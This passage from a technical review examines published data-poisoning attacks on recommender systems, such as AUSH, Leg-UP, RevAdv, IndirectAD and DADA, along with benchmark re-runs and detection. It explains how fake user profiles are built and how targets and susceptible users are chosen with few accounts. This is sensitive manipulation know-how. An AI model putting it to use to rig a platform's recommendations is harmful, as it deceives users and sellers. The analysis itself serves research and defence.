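| Car products, WRMF | 0.3069 | 0.9213 | 0.9268 |
| Car products, neural collaborative filtering | 0.7462 | 0.6484 | 0.8574 |
| FilmTrust, ItemAE | 0.4807 | 0.9544 | 0.9534 |
| FilmTrust, Mult-VAE | 0.9726 | 0.9730 | 0.9689 |
| Tools, LightGCN | 0.0273 | 0.2064 | 0.0456 |
| Tools, neural collaborative filtering | 0.8827 | 0.1988 | 0.7749 |

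PC-Attack with limited data beat the random attack in 13 of the 21 combinations of dataset and victim. It won on all seven victims with the FilmTrust dataset but on only two of seven with the tools dataset. The comparison means little for some systems, because random fillers are already enough to get the target item shown to almost every user. The results also leave out the unpoisoned systems, and the columns for two of the rival attacks are identical to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

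Hiding 90% of the data from the attacker has an irregular effect. It cut PC-Attack's hit ratio from 77% to 20% against one tools recommender, yet the attack did better with limited data in 10 of the 21 cases. Zeng and colleagues report that on FilmTrust the attack weakens gradually as the attacker sees less. That is hard to reconcile with their main results, in which the attack did better with limited data against five of the seven victim recommenders on FilmTrust.

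It is also unclear how much the Yelp data helped, because the paper doesn't compare PC-Attack with a version that skips training on outside data. On FilmTrust, replacing the Yelp data with one of the smaller Amazon datasets made little difference. On the car data, however, replacing it with the tools data lowered the hit ratio on all seven victim models, including a drop from 65% to 37% on neural collaborative filtering.

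### Copying users from a similar service

If two services offer the same items, an attacker can copy real users' profiles from one to the other. *Model-Agnostic Poisoning Attacks on Recommender Systems via PPO* (Agate, Lo Re and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ratings from MovieLens and Netflix. The attack groups similar users of the source service and selects those likely to influence the target item. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error, then adds, removes or changes a few of their ratings. The agent trains on a matrix factorization surrogate fitted to the source service's data, and its reward is the change in the target item's hit ratio.

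Against NeuMF, the attack brought the hit ratio to about 0.25 with 3% fake users, compared with 0.02 for copying randomly chosen users and 0.095 for linking the target to popular items. Selecting and editing the profiles carefully therefore seems to matter a great deal, even when the attacker has none of the victim's training data.

This attacker has two other advantages. The victim's catalog contained only films that appear in both datasets, so all the ratings in a copied history could carry over. That much overlap is plausible for films or music but not for a marketplace full of one-off listings. The attacker also controls accounts on the victim's platform, observes their recommendations and adjusts the fake users accordingly. Agate and colleagues do not report a version without this feedback, so we can't tell how well the attack would work with only another platform's data.

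They also kept only ratings from before the end of 2005 in both datasets, so that the two periods matched. A real attacker with an old public dataset would not have this match. None of these experiments tests an attacker whose data is older than the victim's. MovieLens ratings are dated, so researchers could easily test this by training the surrogate on ratings up to one date and the victim on ratings up to a later one. Old data might still work well for classic films, whose audiences change slowly, but it would probably work badly for news or fashion, where the attacker's copy would lack many of the items that now connect users.

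## Independent re-runs of published attacks

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own attacks. They choose the datasets, the victim models and the settings of the rival attacks, and each choice can favor the new method. Other researchers can check these results by re-running many attacks in one setup. At least three software libraries exist for this purpose: RecAD, ARLib and ShillingREC. Such checks are especially important for attacks that generate fake users with neural networks, because these attacks have many parts that can go wrong.

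### How a network learns to write fake users

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces artificial examples, in this case the rating histories of fake users. The discriminator looks at a history and estimates the probability D that it belongs to a real user. Both networks train on the same quantity:

H = average of log D over real users + average of log(1 − D) over fake users

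The discriminator is trained to raise H and the generator is trained to lower it. If the discriminator scores a real user 0.9 and a fake one 0.2, H is −0.33. If the generator improves until the fake user scores 0.6, H falls to −1.02.

A plain GAN learns only to imitate real users, which doesn't by itself promote anything. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles*, tested two plain GANs against NMF, a form of matrix factorization, on MovieLens-100K. Neither got the target into anyone's top ten, while the random attack reached 10% of users. They proposed AUSH, which builds each fake user from a real one:

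1. Pick a real user with enough ratings as a template.
2. Keep a random selection of the template's ratings as fillers.
3. Let the generator add ratings for a few "selected items", which the attacker has chosen because they are popular or belong to the target's genre.
4. Give the target the highest rating.

Besides H, the AUSH generator minimizes two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between its ratings of the selected items and the template user's ratings. The shilling loss is the squared difference between its ratings and the maximum, so that the fake users appeal to fans of the selected items. The two losses can conflict. If the template user gave a selected item two stars, the reconstruction loss is smallest at a rating of 2 and the shilling loss at 5, so their sum is smallest at 3.5.

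The AUSH attacker needs real users' ratings but no knowledge of the model. AUSH uses no surrogate model, and none of its losses measures whether the target item would be shown to anyone. Of a fake user's 94 ratings on MovieLens-100K, AUSH copies 90 unchanged from a real user, generates three with its neural network, and gives the last to the target item.

Leg-UP, which the same team published in 2022, adds a surrogate. Its attacker has all the ratings but no knowledge of the victim model. The generator is an autoencoder that rewrites the template's ratings. It learns separate thresholds between star ratings for each fake user, because some people rate more strictly than others. The surrogate, usually WRMF, trains on the real and fake users together. The attack uses the same cross-entropy loss as RevAdv and unrolls only the last training step. Three models therefore train in turn, and each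 update changes the training problem for the other two.

*Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) also describes GSA-GANs, a gray-box GAN attack from 2022. Its designers used existing fraud detectors to check whether its fake users could pass as real. Neither RecAD nor ARLib lists GSA-GANs among its attacks, so their comparisons don't test its results.

### The designers' own results

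Lin and colleagues tested AUSH with 50 fake users, equal to 5.3% of the real users on MovieLens-100K, 6.4% on FilmTrust and 1.7% on Amazon car products. The table shows HR@10 for random targets. NNMF is a neural version of matrix factorization. The average attack gives random filler items ratings close to their averages, and the segment attack gives the selected items the highest rating and the filler items the lowest.

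| Dataset and victim | Random attack | Average attack | Segment attack | AUSH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, NMF | 0.0995 | 0.1787 | 0.0380 | 0.1849 |
| MovieLens-100K, NNMF | 0.0411 | 0.1112 | 0.0069 | 0.1704 |
| FilmTrust, NMF | 0.3140 | 0.2241 | 0.1978 | 0.2821 |
| FilmTrust, NNMF | 0.2083 | 0.2340 | 0.1240 | 0.3614 |
| Car products, NMF | 0.0406 | 0.0241 | 0.1132 | 0.0541 |
| Car products, NNMF | 0.0426 | 0.0392 | 0.0242 | 0.0254 |

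AUSH was clearly ahead in two of these six tests and narrowly ahead in a third. On the car data, one simple attack reached about twice as many users as AUSH against NMF, and another beat AUSH by a similar margin against NNMF. These results are mixed, whereas Lin and colleagues describe AUSH as "powerful on a wide range of recommendation models".

Lin and colleagues tested Leg-UP on seven datasets against six victim models, again with 50 fake users. It had the highest HR@10 in 30 of the 42 combinations, the segment attack in eight, and RevAdv in two.

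They also removed or replaced parts of Leg-UP one at a time. The results against NeuMF, which they had altered to predict star ratings, vary a great deal:

| Version of Leg-UP | MovieLens-100K | FilmTrust | Car products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.1833 | 0.4546 | 0.3333 |
| AUSH's reconstruction loss instead of the surrogate | 0.3131 | 0.6868 | 0.3712 |
| No discriminator | 0.5627 | 0.9293 | 0.2807 |
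| Ordinary rounding to whole stars | 0.0162 | 0.2450 | 0.2611 |

The complete version was never the strongest. As expected, the discriminator often weakens the attack, because it forces the generator to compromise between promoting the target and looking realistic. More surprisingly, the surrogate's attack signal also weakened the attack against the neural model on all three datasets. Across all six victims, the signal helped in 12 of 18 cases, mostly against older models such as SVD and Slope One. This suggests that the generator learned to attack WRMF and that what it learned transferred poorly to the neural model.

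Changing how the generator rounds its ratings reduced the hit ratio on MovieLens-100K by a factor of 11. An attack this sensitive to its details will probably be hard for others to reproduce. Lin and colleagues also give a single hit ratio for each case, without standard deviations.

The team that designed AUSH reported its results against NMF in two papers, which allows a small reproducibility check. The results for MovieLens-100K and FilmTrust match to four decimal places, but the hit ratio for car products nearly tripled, from 0.0541 in the first paper to 0.1466 in the second. Different targets or settings could explain the change.

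The descriptions of the data would also make the tests harder to repeat. Both papers say that users with fewer than 15 ratings were removed, but their statistics for the car data give an average of seven ratings per user. Either the researchers didn't apply the rule to that data, or the statistics describe the data before filtering.

### RecAD's comparison

Wang and colleagues compared eight attacks in RecAD. They gave RevAdv, AUSH and Leg-UP 20% of the data, and the four simple attacks and a plain GAN all of it. These are the results for HR@10:

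| Attack | MovieLens-1M | Yelp | Amazon games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0050 | 0.0114 | 0.0000 |
| Random | 0.0050 | 0.0078 | 0.0000 |
| Average | 0.0016 | 0.0053 | 0.0085 |
| Bandwagon | 0.0059 | 0.0066 | 0.0050 |
| Segment | 0.0069 | 0.0057 | 0.0397 |
| Plain GAN | 0.0023 | 0.0143 | 0.1646 |
| RevAdv | 0.0078 | 0.0187 | 0.0441 |
| AUSH | 0.0071 | 0.0135 | 0.0583 |
| Leg-UP | 0.0094 | 0.0068 | 0.1847 |

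Wang and colleagues do not name the victim model or the attack size for this comparison. The sample scripts in their code release train a LightGCN victim on clicks and give the attacker the ratings of a random 20% of users, so the comparison probably used this setup.

RecAD's detection tests allow an estimate of the attack size. One detector wrongly flagged 1.5% of the real users and correctly flagged 3.4% of RevAdv's fake ones, and a tenth of the accounts it flagged were fake. These figures imply about one fake user for every 20 real ones. If the attack comparison used the same ratio, Leg-UP used roughly 300 fake users on MovieLens-1M to reach 26 extra people, or more than 11 fake users per extra person.

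On Yelp, five of the eight attacks made the target item less visible. Leg-UP cut the item's audience from about 620 people to 370, so an attacker who trusted the original paper would have paid for perhaps 2,700 fake accounts and harmed the item they were meant to promote. RevAdv did best, adding about 400 people.

The ranking of the attacks also depends on the length of the list. Leg-UP had the highest HR@10 on both Amazon and MovieLens-1M. With lists of 50 on Amazon, however, it reached only 23% of users, while AUSH reached 44% and RevAdv 43%. On MovieLens-1M, its HR@50 was 0.0283, slightly below the 0.0297 without any attack. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that RevAdv and AUSH performed best "across all metrics and datasets" is therefore not true of HR@10 on these two datasets.

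Another surprise is that the plain GAN achieved 89% of Leg-UP's hit ratio on the Amazon data, although Lin and colleagues had found it worse than simple attacks. The GAN had more data than Leg-UP in this test, so the comparison isn't equal, but the result weakens the case that a GAN needs special additions to work as an attack.

### Why Leg-UP succeeded on Amazon and failed on Yelp

The three datasets differ in size and in how much is known about each item:

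| | MovieLens-1M | Yelp | Amazon games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 5,950 | 54,632 | 3,179 |
| Items | 3,702 | 34,474 | 5,600 |
| Interactions per item | 153 | 39 | 7 |
| HR@10 of an average item | 0.0027 | 0.0003 | 0.0018 |
| HR@10 of the target before the attack | 0.0050 | 0.0114 | 0.0000 |
| Change in audience with Leg-UP | +26 | −251 | +587 |

The number of interactions per item is a better guide to a dataset's vulnerability than sparsity. Yelp's interaction table is only 0.07% full and Amazon's is 0.22% full, so judging by sparsity, Yelp should have been easier to attack, but Amazon was. If the attack size was 5%, about 160 fake users clicked on an Amazon item that probably had only a handful of real clicks, and they would have almost entirely determined its vector.

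The targets may matter even more. Before the attack, the Amazon target appeared on almost nobody's list, so its hit ratio could only rise. On Yelp, the system already recommended the target about 40 times as often as an average item. (Wang and colleagues don't specify whether they counted several targets together. If they did, the multiple would be smaller.) Such an item has real fans, and its vector lies near theirs. Fake users with badly chosen fillers can pull it away from these fans without bringing it close to anyone else. That would explain why the Yelp target lost almost 200 viewers even under the random attack.

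RecAD also ran Leg-UP in conditions far from those its designers had tuned it for. Their Yelp data had 2,762 users, about a twentieth as many as RecAD's, and their largest dataset had 7,845. Their attacker had access to every rating. They trained most of the victims to predict stars, whereas RecAD's scripts train the victim on clicks. Much of what the Leg-UP generator learns, including the threshold between four and five stars for each fake user, has little or no effect on a victim trained only on clicks. The same is true of AUSH, whose designers left neural collaborative filtering out of their tests because that model was made for clicks. If every rated item counts as a click, AUSH amounts to copying part of a real user's history and adding the target and a few selected items. This still worked on all three datasets.

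Wang and colleagues instead blame the simultaneous training of three models, which they say makes the results depend heavily on the random starting values, a well-known problem with GANs. This is plausible, since Leg-UP's results changed considerably when its designers altered a component or, in one case, replaced the surrogate.

RecAD's comparison can't confirm that instability is the cause, because it gives one number per attack and dataset, with no repeated runs or error bars. Anyone with the code could test this by running the attack ten times on Yelp from different starting values. If instability is the cause, the results should vary widely, with some probably above 0.0114, but if the cause is the dataset or the target, they should all be low.

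Even without error bars, the rise from zero to 587 people on Amazon is too large to be chance, at least for that target. But RevAdv, AUSH and the segment attack are within 0.0009 of one another on MovieLens-1M, or about five people, which is too small a difference to rank them.

In another re-run, by Liu and colleagues on MovieLens-100K and Gowalla, Leg-UP beat the random attack in five of six cases, but never by a large margin. This suggests that its effect usually falls between the strong result on RecAD's Amazon data and the harmful one on Yelp.

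### ARLib and ShillingREC

ARLib covers more attacks than RecAD. Its documentation (Ma, Wang and Li, *ARLib*) lists 14 attacks and ten recommenders, including several contrastive models. RevAdv is not among the attacks. The survey that introduced the library prints no results and refers readers to a page of findings on the code site. The documentation also adds to the confusion over terms by labeling AUSH and Leg-UP gray-box but RAPU white-box, even though the attacker in RAPU has damaged data and doesn't know the victim model.

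Cheng and colleagues built ShillingREC partly because they considered the other libraries unfair. They say that RecAD is mainly for attacks on star ratings, and that ARLib converts such attacks to clicks, which may put the attacks at a disadvantage. Yet their own main comparison also converts AUSH to clicks. They tested AUSH on star ratings too, but there they measured the recommender's overall prediction error, which doesn't show whether the attack promoted any item. On MovieLens-100K, AUSH raised NeuMF's average error from 0.754 to 0.762 stars.

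The comparison on clicks used random targets and an attack size of 20%, at least four times the usual level. On MovieLens-1M, that is about 1,200 fake users. CiaoDVD is a smaller set of film ratings. The table shows HR@10:

| Dataset and victim | No attack | Random attack | Bandwagon attack | AUSH | RevAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, matrix factorization | 0.0003 | 0.0013 | 0.0002 | 0.0945 | 0.0005 |
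| MovieLens-1M, NeuMF | 0.0010 | 0.0077 | 0.0049 | 0.0101 | 0.0044 |
| MovieLens-1M, LightGCN | 0.0013 | 0.0029 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0020 |
| MovieLens-1M, SGL | 0.0012 | 0.0010 | 0.0013 | 0.0008 | 0.0045 |
| CiaoDVD, matrix factorization | 0 | 0.0108 | 0.0022 | 0.0303 | 0.0303 |
| CiaoDVD, NeuMF | 0 | 0 | 0.9632 | 0 | 0.6320 |
| CiaoDVD, LightGCN | 0 | 0.0195 | 0.0606 | 0.0844 | 0.4004 |
| CiaoDVD, SGL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0022 | 0.3420 |

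On MovieLens-1M, AUSH's target items reached 9% of users when the victim model was matrix factorization, but the attack had almost no effect on LightGCN. RevAdv did worse than the random attack on three of the four victim models. Cheng and colleagues therefore generalize too far when they conclude that AUSH and RevAdv are more effective than simple attacks, though most of the CiaoDVD results support them. They also conclude that SGL is the most robust model, but on MovieLens-1M RevAdv gained about as much on SGL as on NeuMF, and more than on matrix factorization or LightGCN.

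RevAdv's results in ShillingREC are hard to reconcile with those of Xie and colleagues, who found that 60 fake users gained 45 people on LightGCN with the same film data. In ShillingREC, 20 times as many fake users gained about four people for an average target. Xie and colleagues used longer lists, counted five targets together and kept only five-star ratings, which could account for part of the gap. The rest may come from the attack settings or from how each team rewrote the attack, in which case ShillingREC understates the danger.

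One CiaoDVD result shows how a weak victim model can distort a comparison. Against NeuMF, the random attack put the target in no user's top ten but in the top 50 for 99% of users. Cheng and colleagues also report a score that gives each hit 1/log₂(position + 1), and its value implies that the target ranked about 42nd for nearly everyone. A recommender that ranks an item in the same place for almost all users is hardly personalizing its lists. With such a victim, the choice of list length can determine whether an attack looks like a complete failure or an almost complete success.

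Cheng and colleagues also found that attacks tend to work better on small datasets, which fits RecAD's results for Amazon and Yelp. But the three datasets also differ in density and subject, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to size.

### What a re-run can settle

Re-running an attack is a good way to find results that depend on special conditions. Leg-UP's failure on Yelp is valuable even without a firm explanation, because the original paper did not indicate that the attack could backfire. Re-runs can also show that a baseline was stronger or weaker than papers on competing attacks had suggested, as with the plain GAN.

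However, a poor result in a re-run does not necessarily mean that an attack is weak. The people who run a benchmark rarely tune every attack for every dataset, whereas a real attacker has one target on one platform and a strong incentive to keep adjusting. Benchmark teams may also make mistakes when they rewrite the code. To distinguish a weak attack from a badly configured one, a benchmark would first need to reproduce the original result with the original data and settings, then change one condition at a time. Neither RecAD's comparison nor ShillingREC's does this.

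Re-runs on public data cannot settle how well an attack would work against a deployed system. Lin and colleagues note that real platforms usually combine several models and update them often, while the libraries train one model once on a fixed table. Wang, Gao and colleagues add that the effect of fake users may fade as real data accumulate, and that researchers have mostly measured only the immediate effect. The fake users are also artificial, and Cheng and colleagues point out that researchers lack data on real fraudulent accounts, so even a perfectly reproducible benchmark might test attacks that differ from real ones.

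## Experiments on the number of fake accounts and the choice of targets

The re-runs used very different numbers of fake users, up to one for every five real users in ShillingREC. Even when the attacker's knowledge stays the same, an attack's success depends on the number of fake users, the item it promotes and the users it tries to reach.

### Percentages and head counts

An attack size of 1% means nine accounts on MovieLens-100K, about 60 on MovieLens-1M and a million on a service with 100 million users. Almost anyone could open nine accounts, but opening a million would take a large operation that can get past registration limits.

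The absolute number of fake accounts is therefore the better measure of the resources an attack needs. Lin and colleagues used 50 fake users because that is roughly enough to reveal differences between attacks. That is reasonable for a comparison, but it is unrelated to how many accounts an attacker could create.

Some kind of percentage seems fairer for predicting the effect, because fake users compete with real ones for influence over the model. *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) simulated users grouped by taste. The target item's predicted rating changed less when the targeted group had more real users per fake one. When all the fake users fell into that group, the effect was confined to it. This suggests counting fake users as a percentage of the intended audience. If a service with 100 million users has 20,000 fans of lute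 music, 200 fake accounts are 1% of that audience but only 0.0002% of the service.

The effect of fake accounts also depends on how many real users the target already has. If a lute album has 50 listeners, 200 fake ones would supply 80% of its clicks. But to be recommended, the album still has to outscore other albums, which may have many more listeners on a large service. Experiments on small datasets can't show which of these two effects would be stronger there.

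The benefit of an attack also grows with the size of the platform. If the rise in hit ratio depended only on the percentage of fake users, a million accounts on the large service would gain as many viewers per account as 60 accounts on MovieLens-1M, although the larger attack would be harder to launch.

Huang and Li (2023), in *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems*, tested an attack with a single fake user. Their attacker has all the ratings but doesn't know the model. The fake user rates up to 50 items, mostly ones that real users rated along with the target item. Across three datasets and seven victim models, the median hit ratio (HR@50) was 17%, typically about two-thirds of what the same method achieved with 50 fake users.

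On the Amazon tools data, an attack on ItemCF with one fake account got the target recommended to 19% of users (about 234 of 1,208). Two simpler attacks, each with one account, did not get it recommended to anyone, so the target was probably on hardly any lists beforehand. Other results are harder to interpret because Huang and Li do not report hit ratios for the systems before the attacks. For neural collaborative filtering on the same data, the hit ratio was 30% with a single random fake user, which suggests either that the targets were already on many lists or that this recommender was extremely vulnerable.

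These datasets have at most 2,928 users, and an average item in the tools data has between three and four ratings, so one more rating can matter a lot. It might also matter for a new product on a large platform, but hardly for an established one. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that small attacks are harmless. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) describes the effect of attacks below 1% on MovieLens-100K as insignificant, but that may be true only of the attacks it simulated.

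### IndirectAD: an attack with 15 accounts or fewer

Mao and colleagues designed IndirectAD for attack sizes of 0.1% and 0.05%. Their attacker has part of the data and doesn't know the victim model. Instead of pushing the target item directly, the attack links it to a "trigger item" that is easier to promote to the intended audience:

1. Train a WRMF surrogate on the available data.
2. For each candidate item, run one round of a gradient attack that promotes it, and record how far the attack loss falls. The item with the largest fall becomes the trigger.
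3. Create fake users with random histories, and add both the trigger and the target to each one.
4. Optimize the fake histories much as RevAdv does, but with the loss α · (target's loss) + (1 − α) · (trigger's loss), where α is 0.5.

The trigger is in effect a filler item that all the fake users share. If ten fake users choose their fillers at random from 20,000 books, any one filler will rarely appear with the target in more than one fake history, but the trigger will appear with it in all ten. This shared item seems to matter more than the new loss. Changing α from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the hit ratio only from 1.04% to 0.98%. In a different test, putting the trigger and the target together in only 30% of the fake histories lowered the hit ratio from 0.74% to 0.40%.

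The main experiment used Amazon books, Amazon art supplies, games on the Steam platform and MovieLens-1M. The table shows the gain in HR@20 in percentage points, with RevAdv as the comparison attack:

| Dataset and stated attack size | Fake users | RevAdv on WRMF | IndirectAD on WRMF | IndirectAD on ItemAE | IndirectAD on Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, 0.1% | 10 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
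| Books, 0.05% | 5 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Art supplies, 0.1% | 9 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Art supplies, 0.05% | 4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Steam, 0.1% | 15 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Steam, 0.05% | 7 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| MovieLens-1M, 0.1% | 3 | 0.21 | 1.16 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| MovieLens-1M, 0.05% | 1 | −0.47 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

On the book data with a WRMF victim model, the new attack IndirectAD raised HR@20 from zero to 0.38% with five fake users and to 1.14% with ten. RevAdv, an established attack, had no effect with either number.

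The attacks reached very few people. The book results in this table are all multiples of 1/1,050, so 1.14% corresponds to 12 hits and 0.38% to four. If these were 1,050 different people, ten fake accounts got the target shown to 12 of them, more than one per account. If Mao and colleagues averaged over several targets, each target was shown to fewer. On MovieLens-1M, the results for a single fake user could easily be due to chance, because the hit ratio of the clean WRMF system differed by 0.47 points between two runs, more than the attack's gain of 0.38.

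Whether RevAdv fails completely on the book data also depends on the test. It scored zero for a group of readers with similar tastes, and its main results for a random third of users also include zeros. In a later experiment on the same data, again with random users, RevAdv reached 0.31% with ten fake accounts and 0.15% with five, compared with 0.74% and 0.19% for IndirectAD. With five accounts, the difference between the two attacks is smaller than the standard deviation of IndirectAD's result.

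Mao and colleagues calculated the number of fake users from the half of each dataset that the attacker sees, but they describe the victim as training on the whole dataset. If so, the real attack sizes were about half the stated ones, and the paper understates how effective the attack was for its size.

They also claim that IndirectAD transfers from WRMF to the two autoencoders "without significant loss of effectiveness". This is true on the Steam data at the larger budget. However, moving to ItemAE reduced the attack's gain by 87% on the art supplies data, and by three-quarters on the books data with five accounts. Mult-VAE was sometimes easier to attack than WRMF.

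An attack with fewer fake accounts requires fewer resources, but the attacker still has to get those accounts past the platform's defenses. Mao and colleagues state that they did not test IndirectAD against a platform's full set of anti-abuse systems, such as bot detection and checks on the timing of clicks, and that their results are not direct evidence about industrial platforms.

### People who are easy or hard to move

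IndirectAD's few hits came from a small part of its audience. In one of the book tests, the target reached the top 20 for about 1% of that audience, while its average rank across the whole audience was around 19,650th out of 20,679. An attacker with few accounts can't raise the target's rank for everyone, and gains nothing by raising it from last place to the middle of someone's ranking.

According to Li, Di and Chen (2022), in *Revisiting Injective Attacks on Recommender Systems*, existing attacks spend much of their effort on users who are hard to sway. They trained WRMF on MovieLens-100K and used its predicted scores to divide real users into easy, medium and difficult groups, by how strongly each already tended toward a random target item. They then ran RevAdv with nine fake users. The difficult users influenced the design of the fake data most, but the hit ratio barely rose among them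 or the medium group.

The cause is RevAdv's cross-entropy attack loss, which gives the most weight to the users who are furthest from seeing the target. Each user's weight in the search is 1 minus the target's share of that user's scores, so a user for whom the target has a 9% share gets a weight of 0.91, while one for whom it has a 42% share gets 0.58.

Li, Di and Chen reverse this in an attack called DADA. For each user who doesn't yet see the target, it tries to increase −log(1 − b · score), where b is a constant. The formula works only while b · score is below 1. The pull is then b/(1 − b · score), which grows with the score. With b = 1, the pull is 2 for a user with a score of 0.5 and 1.1 for a user with a score of 0.1. Users who already see the target have no pull. A second term gives more weight to users whose scores the attack has changed least so far, so that the attack doesn't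 affect only one large community of similar users.

The table shows how many more people saw at least one of five random targets in their top ten, at an attack size of 1%:

| Dataset and victim | Random attack | RevAdv | DADA, easy-user term only | Complete DADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, WRMF | 1 | 11 | 23 | 30 |
| MovieLens-100K, neural collaborative filtering | 4 | 13 | 31 | 40 |
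| MovieLens-100K, LightGCN | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| MovieLens-1M, WRMF | 1 | 19 | 35 | 55 |
| MovieLens-1M, neural collaborative filtering | 10 | 40 | 43 | 45 |
| MovieLens-1M, LightGCN | 4 | 37 | 52 | 63 |

Concentrating on easy users about doubled RevAdv's gain in three of the six cases and added little in two. The attacker had all the data and used WRMF as the surrogate, with the same settings as the WRMF victim. The comparison also favors DADA somewhat, because DADA was tuned and the other attacks were left at their default settings. Even so, the explanation is convincing, and it means published results for RevAdv and similar attacks understate what an attacker could do with the same number of fake accounts.

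Christakopoulou and Banerjee had similarly argued in 2018 that an attacker trying to push an item down needs to influence only the people who are likely to see it. Without the interaction data, however, the attacker would find it hard to guess which users are easy to influence. In *Assessing the Impact of a User-Item Collaborative Attack on Class of Users* (2019), very active users resisted attacks better than less active ones on MovieLens, but worse on Yelp.

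DADA also tests how the gain grows with the number of accounts. On Gowalla, with 13,149 real users and lists of 50, one fake account gained about ten people, 13 accounts gained 26 and 131 accounts gained 138, so the gain per account fell from about ten people to about one. However, Mao and colleagues found the opposite pattern on the book data with a WRMF victim, where reducing the number of accounts from ten to five cut IndirectAD's hits by two-thirds. A result at 1% is therefore a poor basis for estimating the effect at 0.01%, because the estimate could be too high or too low.

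### Popular and unpopular targets

Attackers can choose whom to reach, but a seller usually has a particular item to promote. In another experiment on MovieLens-1M, Li, Di and Chen divided the films into fifths by popularity and attacked WRMF with 60 fake users. These are the results of RevAdv for lists of 50, again counting a hit for any of five targets:

| Popularity of targets | HR@50 before | HR@50 after | People gained | Relative gain |
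|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 0.5421 | 0.5839 | 252 | 8% |
| Second fifth | 0.2471 | 0.2880 | 247 | 17% |
| Middle fifth | 0.0764 | 0.1448 | 413 | 90% |
| Fourth fifth | 0.0025 | 0.0058 | 20 | 132% |
| Bottom fifth | 0.0000 | 0.0006 | 4 | Undefined |

The relative gain rises steadily as the films get less popular, but the number of users gained is highest for films of middling popularity and falls to almost nothing for the least popular. This is probably because many of the users who are easy to move toward a popular film already see it in their recommendations, while hardly any users are easy to move toward an obscure one. Films of middling popularity may rank just below the top 50 for many users, so a small push is enough to get them recommended.

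Relative comparisons between attacks have the same weakness. For the least popular films, DADA's hit ratio was 87.5% higher than that of the best rival attack, but that lead was about four people out of 6,040. For the most popular films, its lead was only 3.3%, or about 118 people.

The pattern on the book data was similar but less regular. With ten fake accounts and ItemAE as the victim, IndirectAD gained 0.39 percentage points (a 73% increase) for the most popular 5% of books and 0.11 points, starting from zero, for books in the bottom half by popularity.

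These results make it hard to compare studies that choose their targets differently. An average over random items mixes a few large gains with many tiny ones, so it can depend heavily on how many moderately popular items are drawn. The results also suggest that fake users are a poor way to promote an obscure item, at least on MovieLens. In the sparser Amazon data, however, a few dozen fake ratings have sometimes put such an item on a large share of recommendation lists.

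### From a place on a list to a sale

*Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* calls its measure the "display rate". This is more accurate than "hit ratio" because no users click on recommendations in these experiments. The datasets record what people did before the attack, so they can't show how anyone would respond to a new recommendation.

When recommendation lists are long, users may not see the target item even if it is on their list. With five fake users and random readers, IndirectAD brought the target book's HR@10 on WRMF to 0.006%, HR@20 to 0.012% and HR@50 to 0.246%. About 95% of the top-50 hits were therefore between 21st and 50th place, where someone who looks only at the first screen would not see them.

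If 5% of the people who see an item click on it and 10% of those who click buy it, an attack that gains 1,000 viewers produces 50 clicks and five sales, while one that gains 12 viewers will probably produce no sales. The real rates depend on the product, the layout and how well the item suits the person. The easy users in Li, Di and Chen's experiment may be more valuable than average because they already lean toward the item, but some of them might have found it without the attack.

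Clicks and sales are also the wrong measure for some attackers. Someone spreading a political message may care mainly about how many people see the headline, which the hit ratio measures more closely.

### One retraining or many

Training the victim only once is especially unrealistic for sequential recommenders, which predict a person's next choice from the order of their recent ones. In *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) attack these models with 1% fake users. Their attacker sees some users' public histories and can query the victim model. But they define the attack with only one victim update, on the real and fake histories together, so the definition doesn't cover what happens to the target after further updates.

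Mao and colleagues try to account for the passage of time by designing the fake users on half of the data and training the victim on all of it. But they split the data by user, not by date, so the victim's data is no newer than the attacker's, and the test measures the effect of missing users instead.

How long a promotion lasts probably depends on how the platform updates its model. If the platform retrains on its full history, the fake clicks stay in the data while real ones accumulate. If it trains only on the last 30 days, the fake clicks drop out after that time and the attacker has to send new ones. If it adjusts its existing model with each day's clicks, the effect might be strong at first and then gradually fade.

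Real users could also keep the promotion going. Some of the people who see the target will click on it, and the next training run will count those clicks as genuine interest. At the assumed click rate of 5%, the 19 people whom RevAdv gained on WRMF with 60 accounts on MovieLens-1M would add about one real click to the 60 fake ones, too few to sustain the promotion. The 234 people whom Huang and Li reached with one account would add about 12, several times as many as an average item in their dataset has, so the promotion could continue after the fake account is removed.

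Researchers could test this with the check-in times in Gowalla or the rating dates in MovieLens. They would add the fake users at one date, retrain the victim model every simulated week on the real data that follows, and simulate clicks on the target at several assumed rates. The hit ratio after ten or twenty updates would be a better guide to an attack's value than the hit ratio after one.

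## Experiments with detection and robust training

In most of the experiments so far, the platform trains on every account, real or fake. A platform that expects fake accounts can defend itself in three ways. Filtering means finding suspected fake users and deleting them before training. Robust training keeps everyone in the data but limits how far a few unusual users can move the model. A certified bound is a mathematically proven limit on the damage, whatever the fake users do.

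### A detector trained on the attack it has to catch

Huang and colleagues tested filtering on MovieLens-100K with random target films. Their detector first uses a classifier to flag suspicious users from five statistics of their ratings. One statistic takes the distance between each of the user's ratings and the film's average, divides it by the number of ratings the film has, and averages the results. A rating one star away from the average counts for 0.005 if the film has 200 ratings and for 0.2 if it has five, so users who rate many obscure films stand out. The detector then counts how many flagged users gave each film the top rating. If more than four did, it treats the film as a possible target and removes only those users.

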